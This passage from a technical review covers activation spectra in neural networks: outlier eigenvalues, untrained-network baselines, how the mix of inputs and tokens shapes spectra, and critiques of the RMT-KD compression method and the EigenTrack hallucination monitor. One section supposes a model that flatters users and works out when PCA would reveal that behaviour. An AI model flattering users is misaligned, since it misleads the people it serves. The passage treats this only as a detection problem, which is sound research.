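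Most other research on outliers during training concerns weight matrices, and its results do not automatically apply to activations. If training adds a term abᵀ to the weights, and the inputs to that layer have covariance C, this term adds variance bᵀCb along a. If the inputs hardly vary along b, a large outlier in the weights adds almost no variance to the activations. Activations can also have an outlier when the weights are purely random, as in the opening example.

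The usual BBP calculation assumes that a spike is independent of the noise around it. This assumption fails for trained weights, because each gradient step adds products of forward activations and backward gradients, which both depend on the random initial weights. Lauditi and colleagues account for this dependence and predict the training step at which an outlier leaves the bulk. In their linear networks, the number of outliers matched the number of outputs. This may explain why a few outliers described CIFAR-10 classifiers well, while GPT-style models changed throughout the bulk. The classifiers have ten classes, but the GPT-style models have about 50,000 output tokens, and one of them was only 768 dimensions wide, so their updates do not reduce to a few directions.

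An outlier can also emerge because the noise around it shrinks. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies the weights of a linear student network that learns to copy a teacher with one strong direction. With step size ε, the random part of the student's weights shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε at every step, while the learned part approaches the teacher. The first outlier should appear at step 14, according to the paper's threshold, when the weight matrix is square, the initial weights are three times the standard scale and ε = 0.1. Very large steps can produce spurious outliers that do not align with the teacher at all.

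### Outliers that disappear or miss the target

Outliers in the weight spectrum may be temporary. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, consider a linear model that learns one direction v from noisy examples. In their main case, the input covariance has eigenvalue 1 in half of the directions and 0.01 in the other half, so training is 100 times faster in the first group. Early in training, the model learns v from the fast directions, and an outlier aligned with v appears. Later, the model fits the noise in the examples along the slow directions. The inputs are small there, so this takes weights about ten times as large, and the bulk spreads until it covers the outlier.

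A strong enough signal produces a permanent outlier, a weak one produces none, and one of intermediate strength produces an outlier that later disappears. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture this three-way division, and their simulations support it. The temporary case does not occur when all input directions have equal variance. In a nonlinear two-layer network, the outliers appeared at about time 0.5, were still present at time 7 and had gone by time 20. At time 7, the top eigenvector had a squared cosine with v of 0.34 in the first layer and 0.38 in the second. A researcher who examined only the final weights would have found no outlier and might have concluded that the network had never learned the signal.

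The same team trained a one-layer attention model, which has separate matrices for values, queries and keys. The value matrix developed temporary outliers whose squared cosine with v reached about 0.47. This is close to the practical maximum of one half, because the method adds each weight matrix to its transpose, which here splits a learned component into a pair of outliers. The query matrix overlapped less with v, at about 0.23. The key matrix also developed outliers, but they overlapped with v no more than a random direction would.

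Coeurdoux and colleagues identified outliers by comparing each spectrum with that of a model trained on data without the signal. The outliers in the key matrix exceeded this baseline, so the signal caused them. But the gradient reaches the keys through the attention weights, and what it adds there does not point along v on either side. Training on the right signal can therefore produce an outlier whose direction carries no information about the target.

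### Running the same inputs through an untrained copy

The most direct control is to build the same architecture with random weights, give it the same inputs and analyse the same layer in the same way. Several random copies are better than one because they show how much the spectrum varies by chance. The comparison should use eigenvalues divided by the total variance, because trained and untrained activations can differ greatly in scale.

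To compare directions between a trained network and a separately initialised one, the researcher can project the same inputs onto an eigenvector from each network and correlate the two lists of scores. The angle between the eigenvectors is meaningless because coordinate 17 of one network has no counterpart in the other. If the brightness scores of the dogs and wolves network have a correlation of 0.95 with the scores on an untrained copy's first component, brightness is an inherited direction. If no single component matches, the researcher can regress the brightness scores on the untrained copy's top ten or twenty components and test the fit on held-out inputs to see whether those components jointly contain the pattern.

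Using all the untrained components would make this test too easy to pass. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear readout can accurately recover almost any smooth property of the inputs from a wide enough random network. In their simulation, each input consisted of 256 cosine functions of two hidden numbers. Once the network's width reached about 100, a linear readout recovered both numbers almost perfectly, with or without training the network.

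At a width of 1,024, the top two components held 99.57% of the variance in a network trained to report the hidden numbers, and about 25% in an untrained one. In the untrained network, the hidden numbers already explained about 70% of the variance along the first component, so training was not the only source of this alignment. Over all components, the hidden numbers explained about 20% of the variance before training. After training, they explained 99% with a strong penalty on large weights and 78% without it. The readouts were equally accurate in both cases, so some of the concentration came from the penalty rather than the task.

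The control can also show that a measure does not detect learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used only that explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A further control, which replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise, scored close to chance.

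A network with random weights still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so features that respond to one word remain easy to explain. Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated a feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. The trained and random models' scores were also less similar when the models were small. Two earlier studies they cite, one using chess games and the other a one-layer language model, found a clear advantage for trained networks. How well a measure separates trained from random networks therefore depends on the data and the model, so researchers have to check it in each new setting.

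In *Correlation Dimension of Natural Language in a Statistical Manifold*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2024) applied the control to a model's outputs. They recorded the probabilities that the largest GPT-2 model gave to the next word at each position in a book, then counted the pairs of positions whose probabilities were within a distance ε of each other. If the count grows as ε^ν for small ε, ν is the correlation dimension. It averaged 6.4 for English books and was similar in three other languages. Randomising the weights raised it to about 80, while giving the trained model shuffled text raised it to 13. The low dimension therefore depends on the trained weights. However, it describes the model's predictions, and the participation ratio of the activations need not change in the same way.

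### Whether a random network is a fair baseline

One objection is that random networks are too weak a baseline, so almost anything looks learned beside them. The theory of spike propagation partly supports this objection, because a random network gradually loses the structure of its inputs, as in the simulation where one signal in three survived two layers. If a trained network has an outlier in layer 20 and its untrained copy does not, training may have created the direction, or it may only have preserved an input direction that random weights would have lost. Comparing the scores with the principal components of the inputs, or of the token embeddings in a language model, helps to distinguish the two. The problem may be milder in networks with shortcut connections, which carry each layer's input forward directly.

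The scale of the weights also matters when comparing a trained model with a random one. Heap and colleagues tested Pythia models with their initial weights, and with random weights that had the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. The models with matched weights resembled the trained models more closely on several measures, especially at large sizes. The researchers suspect this is because weights grow during training. Someone who compares a trained model only with its initial weights could therefore mistake a change of scale for a learned feature.

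Other baselines hold more of the trained network fixed:

| Baseline | What it shares with the trained network | What a difference may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Architecture and starting point | Everything training did, including changes in weight scale |
| Random weights with matched mean and variance | Architecture and weight scale | Structure in the weights beyond their scale |
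| The same, with trained embeddings kept | Also the learned token vectors | What the later layers learned |
| Earlier checkpoint | All training up to that point | Later training only |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and optimiser | The relation between inputs and labels |

Earlier checkpoints show when a direction appeared. Wang and colleagues compared a network after 0, 10, 20 and 50 gradient steps. With random weights, the alignment between the leading eigenvector and the class labels decreased with depth, but after 50 steps it could increase with depth. The earlier comparison of Gemma's assistant and base versions follows the same principle. Outliers can be temporary, at least in weights, so comparing a series of checkpoints is safer than comparing just two.

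Training a classifier on shuffled labels tests a narrower claim, because the images and the optimisation procedure stay the same. The classifier may still develop outliers by memorising the labels. If a direction appears with the true labels but not with shuffled ones, the relation between images and labels must have contributed to it. Language models have no separate labels to shuffle. The next word is both the target and part of the following input, so breaking the relation between input and target requires changing the text itself.

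## How the choice of inputs changes the spectrum

A trained network and an untrained copy, compared on the same inputs, differ only in their weights. Changing the inputs to a fixed network also changes the spectrum, and part of this change can be predicted with simple algebra.

Suppose a dataset combines K sources, such as news, fiction and Python code. Source k supplies a share pₖ of the activations, which have mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ. The overall mean is μ = Σ pₖμₖ. The deviation of an activation from the overall mean splits into two parts:

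x − μ = (x − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ)

Within source k, x − μₖ averages to zero, so the cross terms drop out of the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. The covariance of the whole dataset is therefore

C = Σ pₖCₖ + Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ.

The Cₖ terms give the average covariance within the sources, and the remaining terms come from differences between the source means. The weighted differences pₖ(μₖ − μ) sum to zero, so K sources add at most K − 1 directions that reflect how the dataset was assembled.

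In the dogs and wolves example, the researcher used equal numbers of midday and dusk photographs, and brightness accounted for 40% of the variance. With two sources, the between-source part of the covariance is p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the fraction of dusk photographs and δ is the difference between the two means. If all the variance along the brightness direction comes from this difference, cutting the dusk photographs to 5% reduces p(1 − p) from 0.25 to 0.0475, and brightness then accounts for about 11% of the variance. The mix of photographs changes how much δ contributes to the spectrum, even though the network still separates the two means by the same distance.

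The within-source part also depends on the mix of sources. If ten equally common sources each spread their variance evenly over 100 directions, their average covariance has a participation ratio of 100 when they all share the same directions and 1,000 when no two sources share any.

At a language model's embedding layer, each distinct token can count as a source. Every occurrence of a token starts with the same vector, so there is no variance within sources. If these vectors were orthogonal and equally long, the eigenvalues of the uncentred matrix would be proportional to the token frequencies. Under its own assumptions, *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar result, that the k-th eigenvalue and the probability of the k-th most common token both fall off as k^(−α), with α above 1. Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the model has dimensions,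 so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but a power law at this layer may still largely reflect how often people use each word.

### When a rare behaviour becomes an outlier

Suppose a model flatters the user in some of its replies, and a researcher hopes that PCA will reveal a direction for flattery. Take both kinds of reply to have unit variance in every direction, with means a distance δ apart. The population covariance is then a spiked model with θ = p(1 − p)δ², where p is the share of flattering activations. An outlier appears when

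p(1 − p)δ² > √γ.

At γ = 0.25, two equally common classes produce an outlier eigenvalue once their means are more than about 1.4 standard deviations apart. If flattery makes up 1% of the data, the means must be about 7.1 standard deviations apart. Collecting 25 times as many tokens lowers γ to 0.01, but the means must still be about 3.2 standard deviations apart for the rare class to produce an outlier.

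| Share of the rarer class | Separation needed, γ = 0.25 | Separation needed, γ = 0.01 | Tokens needed for a separation of 3, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 810 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 6,200 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 3.2 | 516,000 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 10 | 51 million |

Making a class ten times rarer multiplies the number of tokens needed by up to a hundred. The number of examples needed from the class itself also rises, from about 400 when the class makes up half the data to more than 5,000 when it makes up 1%.

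A rare class can be easy to recognise and still produce no outlier. With a separation of 7, a cutoff halfway between the means along the true direction would misclassify only about 2 activations in 10,000. But if the class made up 1% of 16,384 tokens, PCA would miss that direction. A researcher with labels could subtract the average of the other activations from the average of the 164 flattering ones and get a direction whose squared cosine with the true one is about 0.66.

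Alternatively, the researcher could collect more flattering replies until they made up half of the dataset. At the same γ, the previously invisible direction would then produce an outlier at about 13.5, far above the noise edge of 2.25. Real layers don't have equal variance in every direction, so the exact distances will differ, but the factor p(1 − p) remains, so the dataset's proportions still affect which directions stand out from the noise.

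### Coherent and shuffled text

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, tested what the dimension of a model's activations measures by comparing coherent sentences with shuffled ones, which keep the same words but lose most of the meaning. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template, using a list of 50 words for each category, such as nationality, job or colour. In some datasets they chose every word independently. In others they tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left fewer free choices per sentence. For each dataset, coherent and shuffled, they recorded the activations at the last token of 10,000 sentences and repeated this on five samples. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and seven Pythia models.

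They measured dimension in two ways. Linear dimension was the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance. Nonlinear dimension, or intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent ways a point can move locally. A curve that twists through all 768 dimensions of a layer has a nonlinear dimension of 1, but its linear dimension can be in the hundreds. Their estimator of nonlinear dimension divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. This ratio gets closer to 1 as the dimension rises, with a median of 1.41 in a two-dimensional cloud and 1.07 in a ten-dimensional one.

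The nonlinear dimension was around ten in every model, while the linear dimension was in the thousands for large models and grew in proportion to the layer's width. Datasets with more free choices had higher values of both. Shuffling raised the linear dimension and sharply lowered the nonlinear one. In most models, the linear dimension also closely followed the size of the text file after compression with gzip, which detects repeated strings without using their meaning. The rank correlation, computed over only eight datasets, was between 0.86 and 1 in seven of the nine models and −0.50 in Pythia-160M.

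Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension reflects the surface variety of the text and nonlinear dimension reflects its meaning. Evidence from training supports this. Linear dimension was linked to file size from the start of training, so the link is inherited in the terms used here. The collapse of nonlinear dimension on shuffled text first appeared around step 1,000, just as the models began to improve on language tasks.

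Two features of the design make the linear result harder to interpret. The 99% cutoff depends mostly on the tail of the spectrum. If eigenvalues fall off as 1/j, covering 99% of the variance takes 93% of the directions in a layer of width 768 and 91% at width 4,096, so growth in proportion to width may have nothing to do with language. Shuffling also changes which words come last. The coherent sentences always end with a noun from the same list of 50, while a shuffled one can end with almost any of about 600 words. Unless every sequence ended with the same punctuation mark, the number of directions that could separate the averages for different last words rose from 49 to about 600. Keeping the last word in place and shuffling the rest would show how much of the increase comes from the change in last words.

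*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) found that shuffling a text's tokens can raise or lower the peak in dimension, depending on which tokens are analyzed. The team took the first 1,024 tokens of 2,244 texts and estimated the nonlinear dimension of each text separately, using all of those tokens. The dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling raised the peak. When they instead built a single point cloud from the last token of one 20-token passage per text, shuffling the tokens in those passages lowered the peak, in agreement with earlier work on last tokens.

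The observation is more convincing than the explanation. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the high dimension of last-token clouds (around 40, compared with around 10 within a text) to weak similarity in meaning between texts, but they give the same reason for the lower dimension of shuffled last tokens. One cause can't easily explain both. Neither group measured the linear dimension within individual texts, so these results do not show whether the effect on the covariance spectrum also reverses.

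### One text or many

The mixture formula helps to explain why token selection matters so much. If each text is treated as a source, the tokens within one text have covariance Cₖ, differences between the texts' average activations supply the between-text part, and a covariance matrix that pools all tokens contains both. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures the two parts separately. Its prompt entropy describes how evenly the tokens of a single text spread over directions, and its dataset entropy does the same for the average activations of many texts. One can rise while the other falls without any contradiction. A last-token spectrum measures neither part, because it uses one token from each text instead of the text's average.

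The nonlinear dimension of a text also varies with its genre. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) estimated this dimension for individual texts from many sources. It averaged 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical writing, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for opinion pieces, informal posts and fiction. The genres ranked in nearly the same order with three language models. They excluded texts shorter than 150 tokens because the estimates for these were unstable.

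Pedashenko and colleagues also measured how much of the variance the top k principal components explain. This share correlated most strongly with nonlinear dimension when k was about 60, which they take as a sign that the linear dimension is about 60. That is weak evidence, because the peak in the correlation shows which part of the spectrum varies with nonlinear dimension, not how many directions the activations occupy.

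If different texts used different directions, a pooled spectrum would look much broader than the spectrum of any single text. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (2024), a small study by the pseudonymous LessWrong user tailcalled, tested whether they do. For each text, tailcalled stacked the activations from every token and layer of Llama 3 8B and found their principal directions without subtracting a mean. tailcalled then restricted each layer's output to the top n directions and looked for the smallest n at which the model predicted the text as well as before. One short text about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 directions.

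Two random subspaces of dimensions a and b in a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of ab/4,096. The overlaps between the subspaces used by four texts matched this formula to within about 1%, as they would if the subspaces were unrelated. However, this measure gives every direction equal weight, whatever its variance. If two texts each used 1,886 directions and had the same top 20 by variance, the expected overlap would rise from 868 to 874, which is less than 1%. The comparison therefore could not have detected a small set of shared high-variance directions.

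The text was also only around 70 tokens long. Across 32 layers, that gives about 2,300 vectors, so the 1,886 directions were most of those the vectors could span.

A follow-up with 1,291 texts generated by the model gave a different result. Summing the projections onto all the subspaces gives a rough count of the texts that use each direction. The counts ranged from about 625 to nearly 1,291. If the subspaces were random and each covered about half the space, every count would lie within about 40 of the average. Some directions were therefore used by almost every text, and none by only a few. Most of these texts were mathematics exercises, which may have made them unusually similar. tailcalled describes the work as a null result from a few days of experimenting and lists several arbitrary choices in the method. A better test would find the top directions of one text and measure how much of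 another text's variance they capture.

### The same inputs at different stages of training

Researchers can avoid these problems when comparing versions of a model by giving every version the same inputs. Li and colleagues used 15,000 passages of web text, cut to at most 512 tokens, and recorded the last layer's activation at the last token. During pretraining, effective rank collapsed early, then expanded, then fell again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The Pythia models improved sharply at answering factual questions during this last phase.

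Li and colleagues then followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three further stages of training. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and during direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. On competition mathematics problems, this last stage made the model more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. They suggest that a model with a narrower spectrum produces a narrower range of solutions, though they describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

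With the inputs fixed, changes in the spectrum must come from the weights, apart from sampling error. The pretraining phases also still appeared when the number of passages, their length and the dataset were changed. But the measurements only describe how a model processes ordinary web text, while the later training stages prepare it for instructions and conversations. Its spectrum on conversations could change differently.

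*Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier paper from Skean's group, measured the entropy of Pythia's spectrum over the course of training, using fixed, random sequences of 512 tokens as inputs. Early in training the entropy was about the same in every layer, and later it fell near the final layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used school mathematics problems and saw Pythia's entropy fall in the middle layers instead, starting around training step 1,000. The different inputs may explain why the entropy fell at different depths, but neither paper isolates their effect.

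### Which tokens enter the matrix

Studies that seem to measure the same thing often build their clouds of points differently:

| Study | Inputs | One point in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens | Last token of a passage |
| Lee and colleagues | 10,000 sequences of 17 words, five times | Last token of a sequence |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens | Any token, with one cloud per text |
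| Skean and colleagues, dataset entropy | Many prompts | Average over a prompt's tokens |
| *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* | A batch of text | Any token, with all texts pooled |

Researchers can compute the spectrum from the last token of each text or from all tokens. In models like GPT-2, only the last token can draw on the whole text, so many researchers choose it. The model also uses that position to predict what comes after the text. If a researcher cuts long texts at a fixed length, the last token is wherever the cut falls. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* instead uses every token in the batch, so long texts get more weight than short ones.

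Skean and colleagues report that models trained to predict the next token have a "compression valley", a steep drop in entropy in the middle layers, and attribute it to the training objective. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the valley to the huge activation on the first token. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in that activation's length correlated at about −0.9 with changes in entropy. Leaving the first token of each text out of the matrix should therefore remove most of the valley.

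Even after activations are averaged over the tokens in each text, the first token can still create a strong direction in the spectrum that tracks text length. Its activation is nearly the same for every input, so its contribution to the average shrinks as the text gets longer. If its norm is 1,000 times that of a typical activation, it contributes a vector with 10 times the typical norm to the average of a 100-token text, but a vector of only typical norm to the average of a 1,000-token text.

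**Context length and position.** The first 32 positions make up half of a 64-token text but only 3% of a 1,024-token text. Early tokens have little context, so shortening the texts changes the mix of activations even if the words come from the same source. The effect of attention sinks also depends on length. Under a simplifying assumption about the vectors that attention averages, Kim and colleagues show that each token contributes one direction to the covariance between positions, with a strength equal to the sum of the squared attention weights it receives. If every token gives 60% of its attention to the first, the first token's sum is 0.36 times the number of tokens, so it doubles when the text doubles in length. The window's length therefore affects the spectra computed by a sliding-window monitor like that of Ettori and colleagues.

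**Language and code.** Languages with equal numbers of documents can still have unequal weights in a pooled covariance matrix. If a tokenizer splits the same content into twice as many tokens in one language as in another, the first language supplies two thirds of the tokens.

Conversational models receive each message inside a chat template, a fixed text that marks who is speaking and may include standing instructions. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the template tokens before the user's first word have the same activations in every conversation. Suppose ten such tokens precede each 100-token message, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, each with unit variance. Each template token then makes up 0.9% of the data. If its activation is a typical distance from the mean, which is 64, it adds a spike of strength 37, well above the 0.5 needed for an outlier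 at γ = 0.25. The ten tokens could therefore produce ten outliers that reflect only the template. Recording only the last token avoids this, but if the template ends with a fixed marker, the spectrum describes the model's state at that marker instead of at the end of the user's message.

### What a paper has to state

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, fitted power laws to the activation spectra of an image network and GPT-2 XL. They found that GPT-2 XL's eigenvalues fall off more slowly than 1/j at every depth, and they interpret this as a property of the code the model uses. Their methods section gives the ranks fitted (10 to 50), the regression method and the rule for discarding dimensions, but not the texts used for GPT-2 XL. Someone who got a different exponent could not tell from the paper whether the model, the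 fit or the text was responsible.

To make a spectrum reproducible, a paper has to state:

- **The network:** the exact model and checkpoint, the layer, and the point within the layer. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, for example, distinguishes activations before and after the nonlinear function.
- **The inputs:** the dataset and version, any filters, and the share of each source, counted in tokens.
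- **The texts:** how many there are, how long they are, where they were cut, and whether they share a template or system prompt.
- **The tokens:** which positions enter the matrix, whether the first token and special markers are among them, and how many tokens each text supplies.
- **The calculation:** whether the researcher subtracted a mean, and whether it was the mean of each text, each source or the whole dataset; any rescaling of activations; and the ranks used in a fit.

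Researchers can easily forget to report which mean, if any, they subtracted. Skean and colleagues define their entropies without subtracting a mean, so their values are not directly comparable with entropies from a centred spectrum.

Researchers can also publish the token count, mean and covariance matrix of each source. The mixture formula then gives the spectrum for any other proportions without running the model again, and readers can use this to see at which proportions an outlier appears. A matrix for 4,096 dimensions takes about 67 megabytes, so publishing one per source is practical for most datasets.

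## Compression and monitoring methods that treat outliers as signal

Some researchers use the Marchenko–Pastur edge to make decisions about a network as well as to describe it. A group at the University of Illinois Chicago has built two such methods. RMT-KD, short for random matrix theoretic knowledge distillation, shrinks a network by deleting the directions whose eigenvalues lie inside the bulk. The other is EigenTrack, the monitor for hallucinations (invented answers) mentioned earlier. Both methods rest on the same argument:

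1. Eigenvalues inside the bulk are noise.
2. Eigenvalues above the edge reflect real structure.
3. The network's task depends on that structure and not on the rest.

### RMT-KD

The procedure of Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-KD*, compresses a network one layer at a time:

1. Train the network until its validation accuracy passes a threshold.
2. Run 10% of the training data through it, record the activations at one layer and compute their covariance matrix.
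3. Set the noise variance σ² to the median eigenvalue, then adjust it to minimise the squared difference between the histogram of eigenvalues and the Marchenko–Pastur density.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed λ₊, the upper edge of the fitted bulk.
5. Insert a fixed linear layer that projects the activations onto these k directions, and narrow the following layers to match.
6. Retrain the smaller network, then repeat the process at the next layer.

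The retraining step minimises

L = α·CE + (1 − α)·KL(p_old ‖ p_new).

CE is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the task, and KL measures how much the new network's predicted probabilities differ from those of the network before the cut. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, a thesis that covers both methods, gives α as 0.7. The process stops when the network is small enough, accuracy falls too far, or outliers make up too small a share of a layer.

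Ettori and colleagues trained three networks from scratch. Two were text classifiers with the architecture of BERT, a 2018 language model. BERT-base had 139 million parameters and BERT-tiny had 44 million. They were trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, detect duplicate questions and determine whether a sentence answers a question. The third network was ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares each result with the rival method that removed the most parameters.

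| Network | Removed by RMT-KD | Accuracy change | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.9% | +1.8% | BERT-of-Theseus: 48.3% removed, +0.6% |
| BERT-tiny | 58.8% | +1.4% | DistilBERT: 54.8% removed, +0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7% | +0.7% | CRD: 45.4% removed, +0.6% |

BERT-base also ran nearly three times as fast on two of its tasks, while ResNet-50 sped up by only 3%. The accuracy figures are less certain than the table suggests. The abstract of the same paper reports a 2% loss at 80% compression, and the text of the thesis reports a slight drop in BERT-tiny's accuracy where its table lists a gain. It is safer to conclude that accuracy stayed about the same.

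An ablation tested other quantiles of the eigenvalues, instead of the median, as the starting value of σ². With starting values below the 20th percentile, the method removed less than 30% of the parameters and accuracy did not change. Between the 40th and 50th percentiles, it removed 60% to 80% and accuracy fell by at most one or two percentage points. Above the 60th percentile, accuracy fell steeply, and on CIFAR-10 the share of parameters removed levelled off near 90%.

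### EigenTrack

For each generated token, EigenTrack joins the activations from several layers, typically one in every three or four blocks, into one long vector. It computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the latest 30 vectors and reduces them to 22 descriptors, including the sum of the five largest eigenvalues, the entropy of the spectrum, the ratios between successive eigenvalues, and two measures of distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory of 16 numbers from one token to the next, turns the sequence of descriptors into a probability of hallucination. The hypothesis is that activations have a few dominant directions when the answer is factual, while hallucination makes their spectrum more like that of noise.

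To induce hallucinations, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* gave models a passage and a question from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, but half the time replaced the question with one that the passage could not answer. A larger language model then judged whether each answer was a hallucination, and these judgments were the labels for training and testing the classifier.

The results are AUROC scores. An AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen factual one, so guessing scores 0.5. EigenTrack's best version scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on seven models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The thesis compares it with four rivals on LLaMA models:

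| Detector | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| LapEigvals | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.871 |
| HaloScope | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
| INSIDE | 0.753 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.809 |

EigenTrack learns from labelled examples, whereas INSIDE's measure, EigenScore, needs no training. *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes EigenScore as sampling several answers to one question and computing the covariance between them. LapEigvals is a fairer comparison for EigenTrack because it also trains a classifier on eigenvalues. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) explains that these eigenvalues come from graphs built from the model's attention weights. EigenTrack's lead over LapEigvals shrinks from 0.057 on the smallest model to 0.023 on the largest.

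### Is the bulk noise?

The quantile ablation counts against the first premise, because changing the quantile moved the compression from below 30% to about 90%. If the histogram determined σ², the fitting step would reach about the same value from any reasonable starting point, and the quantile would hardly matter. A researcher could get similar figures without random matrix theory. Deleting every direction with an eigenvalue below the 20th, 50th or 70th percentile would remove 36%, 75% or 91% of the weights in a matrix that shrinks in both dimensions.

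The two rules agree because the calibration sets are large. A tenth of the sentiment dataset is about 6,700 sentences. If each has ten tokens, γ is about 0.011 for BERT-base's 768 dimensions, and the edge is only 1.23 times σ². With σ² set to the median, the rule deletes somewhat more than half of the directions in any spectrum that declines steadily. A sample this large has little sampling noise, and a deterministic network adds no other noise, so most of the deleted variance comes from real differences between activations.

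Ettori and colleagues plot the fitted Marchenko–Pastur edge but don't report how well the law fits. In BERT-base's deeper layers, they found broader spectra with a smoother decline and more eigenvalues above the edge, which seems closer to a power law than to a flat bulk with a few spikes. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026), which applies the law to weight matrices, gives example fit errors of 0.01 and 0.74 for two layers of one image model. The same cutoff rule would be much easier to defend in the first layer than in the second.

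The spiked model can be useful for compression without this premise. *eOptShrinkQ* (Su, 2026) uses it to split the vectors that a language model stores for earlier tokens into a part described by a few directions shared across the context and a remainder specific to each token. The method treats the remainder as information too, and stores it at low precision instead of discarding it. On a set of 16 long-text tasks, it used about 2.2 bits per number and outperformed a competing method that used 3.0.

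### Are the outliers real structure?

With about 87 tokens per dimension, as in the sentiment example, most of RMT-KD's outliers would probably remain if more tokens were sampled, but they may still have little relevance to the task. The formulas for both methods do not subtract the mean activation, so it can appear as the largest outlier.

Layer normalisation does not guarantee zero mean and equal variance, although the thesis uses it to justify that assumption. It centres and rescales each token's activations across that token's coordinates, so a single coordinate can still have the same large value on every token, and some directions can still vary far more than others.

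The number of outliers also depends on how the researcher counts samples. For ResNet-50, every position in an image is a separate sample, so 5,000 images and an 8 × 8 grid of positions give 320,000 samples, many of them nearly identical. The formula for the edge then underestimates the sampling noise. In related work on compressing stored vectors, *Ablation, Statistical Inference, and Validation for KV-Cache Compression* (D'Alberto, 2026) reports that the effective dimension followed the calibration budget instead of the true rank of the data. RMT-KD's rule could behave similarly, since a larger calibration set lowers the edge towards σ² and more directions then exceed it.

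Neither method includes an untrained network as a control, so the outliers may be inherited from the inputs.

### Does the task need the outliers?

For any given k, RMT-KD keeps exactly the directions that ordinary PCA would keep. The law only chooses k. To show that the outliers matter, and that the cutoff is in the right place, the compressed network has to beat some alternatives:

- **Random directions:** the same number of directions, chosen at random, with the same retraining.
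- **Variance-matched directions:** a few weak outliers against a larger group of bulk directions that holds the same total variance. Matching all the outliers at once may be impossible, because the whole bulk may hold less variance than they do.
- **A narrow network from the start:** the final architecture, trained for as long as the compressed network was in total.
- **More training without compression:** the original network with the same extra rounds of training and distillation.

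Ettori and colleagues report none of these comparisons, and retraining could explain much of their result. Projecting activations onto 300 random directions out of 768, then rescaling, typically changes a squared distance by only about 6%, so the retrained layers would still receive most of the information about which inputs resemble each other. Retraining could also account for the gains in accuracy, because the first training phase can end once accuracy passes a threshold, typically 90% of the expected score, and the network is trained again after every cut. A network with 139 million parameters and no pretraining can also easily overfit a small dataset, so a narrower one might do better whichever directions it kept.

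Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing control in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, a study of weight matrices. They set selected singular values in the attention layers of pretrained models to zero, without retraining. Deleting all the outliers in Mistral 7B reduced its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.7% to 26.9%, where guessing gives 25%. Deleting an equal number of randomly chosen bulk values from LLaMA-2-7B reduced its score from 45.8% to 32.9%.

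The difference is large, but the two deletions were made in different models, and the comparison controls for the number of singular values deleted but not their size. In LLaMA-2's query matrices, which help determine the attention weights between tokens, the outliers account for about 88% of the sum of squared singular values.

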